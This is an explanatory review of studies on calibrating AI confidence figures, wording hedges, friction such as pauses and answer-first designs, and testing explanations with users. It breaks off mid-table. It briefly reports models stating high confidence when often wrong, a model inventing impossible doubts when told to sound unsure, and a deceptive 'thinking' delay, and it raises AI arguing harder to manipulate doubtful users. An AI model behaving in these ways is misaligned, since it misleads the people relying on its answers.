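A confidence figure takes about a second to read, while a two-sided explanation can take a minute or two. The figure is useful only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Someone weighing the consequences of relying on the answer also needs the figure to match how often the AI is right, but "97%" looks just as precise when the AI is right only 80% of the time.

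### Where the figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and scale them to add up to 100%. If A has a probability of 0.45 and the other three letters total 0.05, the model's confidence in A is 0.45/0.50, or 90%. Models that sort cases into classes, such as "repays" and "defaults", output a probability for each class directly.

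A model's confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the model can phrase the same answer in many ways and the probability of one phrasing is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

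Asking the model for a percentage is simpler and works with any chatbot. But the model generates that number like any other text, and Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that asking is less accurate than reading the probabilities.

A developer can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 attempts name the same drug, the confidence is 70%. This takes about 20 times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

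### Measuring and correcting model calibration

The usual measure of model calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). You sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

| Stated confidence (invented data) | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Weighted gap |
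|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 94% | 80% | 14 | 0.5 × 14 = 7 |

The ECE here is 10 percentage points. It can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction.

A low ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence figures help anyone find the mistakes. An AI that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, has an ECE of zero. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. If three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence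 in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The difference matters a lot in practice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time but has well-calibrated confidence. A developer who wanted to reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also have to withhold more than half of the correct ones.

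Correcting a model's calibration is fairly easy for a developer who has enough questions with known answers. The crudest way is to replace each group's confidence with its accuracy, so the model in the table would show 80% instead of 94%. Temperature scaling is smoother. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, T, before turning them into probabilities. With two options whose raw scores differ by g,

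confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

If g is 3.5, the uncorrected confidence (with T = 1) is 97%. Setting T to 2.5 lowers it to 80%. The developer picks the T that best fits the known answers. Both methods barely change how answers are ranked, so they do little to improve the AUC. The developer also has to repeat them when the model or the kind of question changes.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) argues for training models to judge their own uncertainty. When its researchers tested confidence scores on people, participants accepted nearly all of the first model's answers, which was sensible given its accuracy, so the researchers switched to a less accurate model. Confidence scores are of little use when an AI is almost always right.

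### How well current models are calibrated

Calibration varies widely between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering systems from six AI companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its stated confidence levels were in the 90–100% band, so a user could hardly have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across the six companies' models, 120 of the 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%, and only 15 had one below 50%.

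*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The best calibrated model was Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident on all four types of question. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models didn't always, so a team can't assume that its confidence display will stay accurate after an upgrade.

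Models have some ability to predict which problems they can solve, even when the problems are very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and put a probability on each. It then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. The AUC was 0.714, which means that if we pair a conjecture it settled with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. That is much too low for someone to rely on the model's stated probability alone.

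### How a wrong figure reverses a decision

Suppose a company uses an AI to read invoices. An error that gets through costs £200. A clerk can check an invoice for £10 and will catch any error. The AI states 97% confidence but is right 80% of the time.

| | If the AI were right 97% of the time | At its true accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of accepting | 0.03 × £200 = £6 | 0.20 × £200 = £40 |
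| Cost of checking | £10 | £10 |
| Cheaper choice | Accept | Check |

Checking pays whenever the chance of an error is above 10/200, or 5%. The displayed chance of error is below that threshold, but the true chance is above it. A company that trusts the display will therefore skip the check and lose an average of £30 per invoice, or £3,000 on every hundred. Checking would still be worthwhile if the clerk caught only some of the errors, as long as that was more than a quarter.

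Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence here. If the AI stated 80% but were right 97% of the time, the company would spend £10 on each check to avoid an expected loss of £6, wasting £4 per invoice. If checks cost more or errors cost less, underconfidence could become the more expensive of the two.

Correcting the figure to 80% would lead the company to check every invoice, at £10 each. A figure that also separated easy invoices from hard ones would save more. If half of the invoices really had a 98% chance of being right and the other half 62%, the company could check only the second half, at an average cost of 0.5 × £4 + 0.5 × £10 = £7 per invoice.

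### What people infer from the text

Chatbots usually don't display a confidence figure, so people have to judge an answer from how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. In the first of two experiments, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence. The researchers chose exam and trivia questions to cover the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

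People's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' figures, a difference the researchers call the calibration gap. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the AI was right. There was also a discrimination gap, since people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
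|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam subject weren't clearly better at this than anyone else.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the models wrote explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. The longest versions were typically 64 to 115 words. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Doubtful wording lowered people's estimates, as it should. But longer explanations raised those estimates without making people better at spotting wrong answers. The AUC was 0.54 for the longest versions and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to have taken length as a sign of accuracy.

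The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They set two confidence thresholds and kept only the ratings where the wording was "not sure" below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" between the two, and "sure" above the upper one. For all three models, both gaps were narrower among these ratings than with the usual explanations. People's estimates were still generally less well calibrated than the models' figures.

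This is good evidence that people can use such wording, but no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. As in Bansal's experiment, doubting the AI didn't help people answer the questions, because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Across all the exam experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models are old, but the effect of length depends on readers' habits, so it may well apply to newer models.

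A model told to sound unsure may also make up reasons for doubt. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. In its unsure version, it suggested that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. Adding a short phrase about confidence to the usual explanation is probably safer than having the model rewrite the whole text in a doubtful tone.

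### Numbers, hedges and first-person doubt

Words fit more naturally into a chatbot's reply than numbers, but small changes in wording can make a large difference to how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia game to measure how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
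|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" would surprise most designers. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a team that uses verbal hedges should choose a few phrases, test them and use them consistently.

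Numbers avoid this problem, but people interpret them differently. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight chatbot users. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads "85% confident" this way will check less than someone who expects 15 such answers in every 100 to be wrong. A label such as "right on about 85 of 100 answers like this" would be harder to misunderstand, but it would have to be true.

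Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots displayed high confidence, such as "85%", and others low confidence, such as "30%". On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 when the displayed confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. People who saw percentages reported slightly less trust than those who saw labels. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, and people might pay more attention if their own health depended on the answer, but the results show that a low figure doesn't guarantee that people will doubt an answer.

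First-person doubt may have more effect on what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), an earlier study by Kim's team, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most with help from an AI that got four right. Half of the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one group, and with impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems" for another. The d' values are calculated from the other two columns.

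| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person doubt | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 |
| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 |

The analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones was exploratory, but overall accuracy also rose significantly, from 63.9% to 72.8%, when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. The gain with impersonal doubt was smaller and not statistically significant.

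The researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges probably worked by making people look things up. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also caught more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge. This kind of hedging seems to make people more careful in general, which helps only if they have the time and means to check. It also made them less willing to use the system again, which could be a problem if people already trust the AI too little.

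Designers can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer instead of rating the whole. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Rating the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's markings to find possible errors.

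### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Even when people understand a confidence figure and act on it sensibly, their decisions may not improve. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from American census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Working alone, the people were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Without a confidence figure, people switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. When they saw the figure, they switched more often if it was above 80%. Their trust was better placed, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

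Zhang and colleagues offer a convincing reason. When the AI was confident, the case was usually easy, so most people had already reached the same answer. When it was unsure, the case was hard for people too. People were also less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. If an AI is right on 55% of hard cases and a person on 50%, the person loses accuracy by rejecting its answers, even if the doubt is reasonable. Steyvers's participants had the same difficulty with the exam questions.

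A confidence figure should therefore help more when people know things that the AI doesn't. Zhang's team tried to test this by hiding marital status from one version of the AI while showing it to participants, but found no significant difference. That version was almost as accurate as the full one, so knowing marital status may not have helped much. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest gain. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) did find that people were slightly more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction (p = .049).

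Confidence figures and explanations might also help people in different ways. *Why not both?* (2025) tested this on a similar income task with an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's prediction, a second also saw its confidence, a third saw both plus how often the AI correctly identified high and low earners, and a fourth saw all of this plus feature weights. The three groups that saw confidence figures were more accurate than the AI, but the prediction-only group wasn't. The fourth group also did better on a quiz about how the model worked.

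The researchers conclude that uncertainty figures improve accuracy and explanations improve understanding, but the evidence for the first claim is weaker. The group that saw only predictions improved most over its unaided answers, and the third and fourth groups had just started out more accurate. Most of the gains came when the person was unsure and the AI was confident. When both were confident, the group with explanations did significantly worse with the AI's help than without it, perhaps because the explanations led some people to abandon right answers.

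### Performance on similar past cases

Many products state only how accurate the AI is overall. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 people in which this figure did not improve decisions. Information about how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. People made better decisions with this information, but they did not report understanding the system any better.

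Suppose an AI reads chest scans with 92% accuracy overall but 60% accuracy on patients who have had lung surgery. A doctor looking at one of those patients needs the 60% figure. The AI might still show 95% confidence on that scan, because its confidence doesn't necessarily fall on cases where it is less accurate. A record of its past results on such patients would reveal the problem.

Zhang's display looked much like this. It told people how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar individuals, but the number was the model's own probability restated as a frequency. The statement was accurate because Zhang's team had checked the model's calibration, but it would be false for an overconfident model.

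To give a true figure, a designer needs past cases with known outcomes and a sensible way to decide which are similar. There may be few similar cases. If the AI was right on 12 of 20, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, so it is better to display "12 of 20" than "60%". For an open-ended chatbot, it may be hard even to say what counts as a similar question.

### What miscalibrated displays do to users

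In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photo from three options, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of participants, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

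| Average stated confidence | Share of advice adopted | Gain in accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People lost about 40% of the benefit of having the AI when its confidence was off by ten points in either direction. The overconfident AI led them to follow more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. GPT-5.6-sol's gap is larger, at about 16 points. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem, and their trust in it was no different from that of people with the calibrated one.

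In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they also came to distrust its predictions, which were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and their results did not significantly improve.

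A miscalibrated confidence figure may do less harm when people are practising a skill. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) had 300 people judge images, first with correct answers as feedback, then with an AI's predictions, and finally alone. As its title states, a miscalibrated AI improved people's own calibration. But someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs an accurate figure, and Li's second experiment suggests that a note such as "this AI tends to be overconfident" is a poor substitute. A team that has measured the error well enough to write such a note can usually correct the figure instead.

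## Making users think before they accept an answer

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure doesn't help users who accept the answer without looking at the figure. Designers can add steps that make users think before they can accept an answer, such as delaying it, asking users for their own answer first, or showing a warning. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses make doctors reconsider a first diagnosis.

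### The first test of cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued that people rarely make the effort to weigh each explanation an AI gives. If that's right, a better explanation won't help until something makes people weigh it.

The researchers showed 199 people photos of meals. For each meal, people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed "AI is processing the image".

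| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance and more than tripled error recovery, but it didn't make people more accurate overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing (about 67%) than without it (72%). When the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did far worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly.

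Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much each person enjoys hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They report that people who enjoy it more benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised this group's accuracy on the complete decision, including the replacement, from 2% to 11%, and the other group's from 3% to 6%. But the two groups gained about equally at naming the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26% respectively, so the inequality may be small.

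The people who enjoy hard thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain explanations, while the other group's ratings hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, participants overall did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. Some of the lower trust may have a simpler cause, since people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

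### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Asking people to answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this with 298 people, who imagined working in a university's student support office. They looked at the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

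People who answered first accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high in the researchers' statistical model. The abstract understates this result by reporting only "no evidence" that answering first reduces overreliance. People who answered first also took longer to finish the whole study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

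Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. Perhaps struggling with the case had made them less sure of themselves, though the study didn't measure this. The result depends on only four wrong predictions, and participants weren't rewarded for being right. Earlier evidence mostly favours answering before seeing the AI's answer. In one study that Spillner and colleagues cite, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had answered first, and in another, answering first led to better decisions.

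Requiring users to answer first is therefore risky as a general rule for products. It makes most sense for professionals who would form their own view anyway, because it adds little work for them. It is also valuable in research, since it lets researchers see when people change their minds. However, an explanation may have a different effect depending on whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's prediction. In Spillner's study, explanations slightly raised people's reported trust when they had answered first and slightly lowered it when they saw the AI's prediction immediately.

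### Where an AI summary appears

Shopping and search sites often put an AI summary above the material it summarises, so people read the summary before they have a view of their own. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four products from Amazon for a friend. After reading the seller's description, they saw either an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product after each step. The researchers edited the summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version.

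The researchers estimated from a statistical model that a summary shifted people's ratings towards its verdict by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, possibly because the seller's description had already given people a favourable view, leaving less room for their ratings to rise.

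People tended to underestimate the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. Wang and colleagues point out that a warning meant to lower trust may not help, because these people already said they preferred the reviews.

The study measured opinions, which have no right answer, so it shows influence rather than overreliance. Participants also had to read the reviews, whereas a shopper on a real site may stop at the summary. Still, the study gives designers a reason to try putting the key evidence above the AI's verdict when the evidence is short enough to read.

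### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

The easiest form of friction to add is a standard warning. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared this kind of warning with two more elaborate methods. They recruited 400 people, who each answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice equally often.

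One group saw the advice as usual. Another also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw the advice with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the argument without the answer, so they had to work out what the AI was recommending. The table shows the results for the law school questions when the person and the AI initially disagreed. The d' values are calculated from the other two columns.

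| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer each significantly reduced overreliance, but people also followed less of the right advice, though that drop was not significant on these questions. The drop was clearer with the jars. When the researchers left out the last step of the AI's calculation, people moved towards bad advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but towards good advice only 67% of the time instead of 91%. Some people were probably content with their own guess and didn't bother to finish the calculation.

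Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between right and wrong advice that people followed, and only on the law school questions. This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because the p-value was .04, the researchers made several such comparisons, and there were only two questions. The disclaimer was also the same for good and bad advice, so it could help people tell the two apart only by making them read more carefully.

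Highlighting led people to rate the AI as less accurate and less helpful. It may also have confused them, because a word such as "roughly" can get a low probability even when the figure in the sentence is certain.

### Adapting to the user's trust

Friction that everyone sees can put off people who already trust the AI too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried changing the AI's behaviour according to each user's trust at that moment. Their participants answered school science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in the following way:

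1. The person answers alone.
2. The AI gives its answer and a confidence figure, and the person makes a final decision.
3. The person learns the correct answer and rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.
4. If the rating is below 5, the AI's next answer comes with a few sentences in its favour. If it is above 8, the next answer comes with one or two reasons why it might be wrong, or with a 10-second pause before the person can decide. Between those ratings, the person sees only the answer and the confidence figure.

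Before testing the method, the researchers checked that trust affects whether people accept an AI's answers. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers report that adapting to trust reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Both figures compare people who had the adaptive AI with people who always saw only the AI's answer and confidence. They cover only moments when trust was low or high and the person had initially disagreed with the AI. The improvement over all disagreements was smaller. They are also the best results from two different experiments. Supporting reasons at low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and counter-arguments at high trust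 improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

"Inappropriate reliance" here is the share of right answers that people reject plus the share of wrong answers they accept, so it can exceed 100%. Srinivasan and Thomason give the underlying numbers for a later test, in which Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, answered the science questions. Each group had 30 people.

| When trust was low or high | Usual AI | Adaptive AI |
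|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Inappropriate reliance (low and high trust) | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final decisions (low and high trust) | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which equals 100% minus inappropriate reliance, grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People with the adaptive AI therefore seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report no significance test for this comparison, but most of the improvements in the earlier experiments were significant.

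Timing mattered as well as content. Showing supporting reasons with every answer made the doctors less accurate, and showing counter-arguments every time helped less than showing them only when trust was high. The 10-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" made little difference when trust was low. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning, and a company that used it would be trying to win trust by deceiving people.

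Real products can't easily copy this method because users don't rate their trust after every answer and often never learn whether the answer was right. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from past interactions, including one based on the AI's recent accuracy. None scored above 0.5 at spotting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means catching every such moment with no false alarms.

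High trust is reasonable when an AI is almost always right. Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that an AI could become a tool for manipulation if it argues harder whenever someone doubts it. It is probably better to slow users down when confidence in the answer is low than to rely on a guess about their state of mind.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, people had to choose an answer. Outside the laboratory they can often leave a question open, ask a colleague or look for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether having an AI makes people less likely to hold off answering. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to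 answer.

The experiments used questions that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so correct answers from the AI can't explain why people with access to it said "I don't know" less often. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised people's confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

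Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the third of the four numbered studies, in which a reminder of these stakes appeared with every question.

| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no stakes | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% |
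| AI available, stakes | 8% | 16% |

Stakes made people with AI consult it less and decline more often, but they still declined much less than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the averages imply that this cost them money, with a loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

Letting people choose whether to see the AI's answer gave them little protection. When nothing was at stake, they asked for the answer on more than five of the six questions, and the results were similar when it appeared automatically. This is a reason to doubt that the button in Buçinca's experiment protects users, at least when clicking it is easier than thinking.

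With an AI that is usually right, it would be sensible to say "I don't know" less often, and participants had no obvious way of knowing that this AI was bad at these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. Still, the findings show that allowing people to leave a question open is not enough. A designer could try making "not sure" as prominent as "accept" and attaching a next step to it, such as sending the case to a colleague.

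### When friction is worth it

Friction slows people down. In Bo's experiment, leaving out the answer to the jar questions nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Friction can also annoy people enough that they stop using a helpful system. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears too often. None of these experiments could measure this, because people typically used the systems for 20 minutes or less. A pause or disclaimer may affect people much more on their first day than after six months.

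Making users think first can also lead them to reject right answers. On Bo's law school questions, leaving out the answer reduced how often people followed right advice by 8 percentage points, and how often they followed wrong advice by 19. If those rates held elsewhere and both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, leaving out the answer would do more harm than good whenever the AI was right in more than about 70% of its disagreements with users. If the AI were right in 90% of them, leaving out the answer would help overall only if following wrong advice did nearly four times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

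Friction is much easier to justify when designers can target the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 200 prescriptions a day with an AI that gets 10 of them wrong. The AI reports low confidence on 20 prescriptions, including six of the ten it gets wrong. Suppose also that a 10-second pause stops the pharmacist from accepting 16% of the mistakes, the reduction in Buçinca's experiment. Pausing only on those 20 would take just over three minutes a day and prevent about one mistake. Pausing on the other 180 would take another 30 minutes a day and prevent about two more mistakes every three days.

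Whether those 30 minutes are worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do. For a drug that is dangerous at the wrong dose, the pharmacist should probably pause however confident the AI is, since current models often give wrong answers with high confidence. For other drugs, the time may be better spent on the flagged prescriptions. The pharmacist may come to treat the absence of a pause as a sign that the answer is safe, so the pharmacy should keep checking a random sample of the prescriptions that don't trigger one.

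To use a pause well, users also need the relevant information in front of them. Ten seconds is long enough to compare a dose with the patient's weight if both are on the screen, but not long enough to find the weight in another system.

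## Testing an explanation with the people who will use it

An explanation that helps one group of people can mislead another. Links to sources made Kim's participants accept fewer wrong answers, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians accepted more wrong answers when the answers had citations. When physicians started out right and the language model was wrong, they kept the right answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation, but only 35% if it had one. When they started out wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. The cited answers may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole change. Still, a company that added source links to a medical product because of Kim's result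 might make the product worse.

### A test protocol

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI that recommends whether to approve each prescription, and wants to know whether to add a written rationale. The test could go as follows:

1. Recruit pharmacists who will use the system, both new and experienced, and give them real past prescriptions on the screen they normally use.
2. Include prescriptions that the AI got wrong, along with the rationales it wrote for them.
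3. Choose half of the pharmacists at random to see only the AI's answer, and show the others the answer with the rationale.
4. Before collecting any data, write down the main measure, the number of people, and the result that would lead the company to drop the rationale.
5. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change, and again with pharmacists who have used the system for several months.

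Simulated users are cheaper than pharmacists, but they are a poor substitute. Nature Asia (2026) reports on a study in which members of the public used language models for medical advice and ran into problems that neither benchmarks nor simulated conversations had predicted. For example, people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, which a test would miss if researchers wrote all the questions.

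The test needs to include wrong answers from the AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave doctors only correct advice, so their experiment couldn't show whether explanations increase overreliance.

If a team has too few recorded mistakes, it can plant some. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in which researchers moved 30% of an AI's ratings of breast scans up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. They left at least a month between sessions so that the radiologists would forget the scans. Explanations made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice that they saw first, and less likely to abandon a correct reading of their own. Planted mistakes are easy to control, but real ones are better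 where they exist because planted ones may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own.

It is just as important to compare against people who see the AI's answer without the rationale, because that comparison shows what the rationale adds. A third group with no AI would show only whether the system helps at all.

Choosing the measures in advance prevents a team from picking whichever result looks best. If a useless rationale has a 5% chance of seeming to work on each of ten independent measures, it has about a 40% chance of seeming to work on at least one. The pharmacy might use the share of wrong recommendations that pharmacists reject as its main measure, and could add a rule that acceptance of right recommendations must not fall by more than five percentage points.

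### Lay people and physicians

Lay people are much easier to recruit than doctors, but the two groups can judge the same medical explanation differently. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians clearly distinguished the better models from the worse ones, while the lay people rated them all favourably. Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians thought them more accurate and complete. These panels are tiny, but a much larger experiment also found that the two groups respond differently.

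Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photos showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photos, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

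| Shown to lay people | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change over all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
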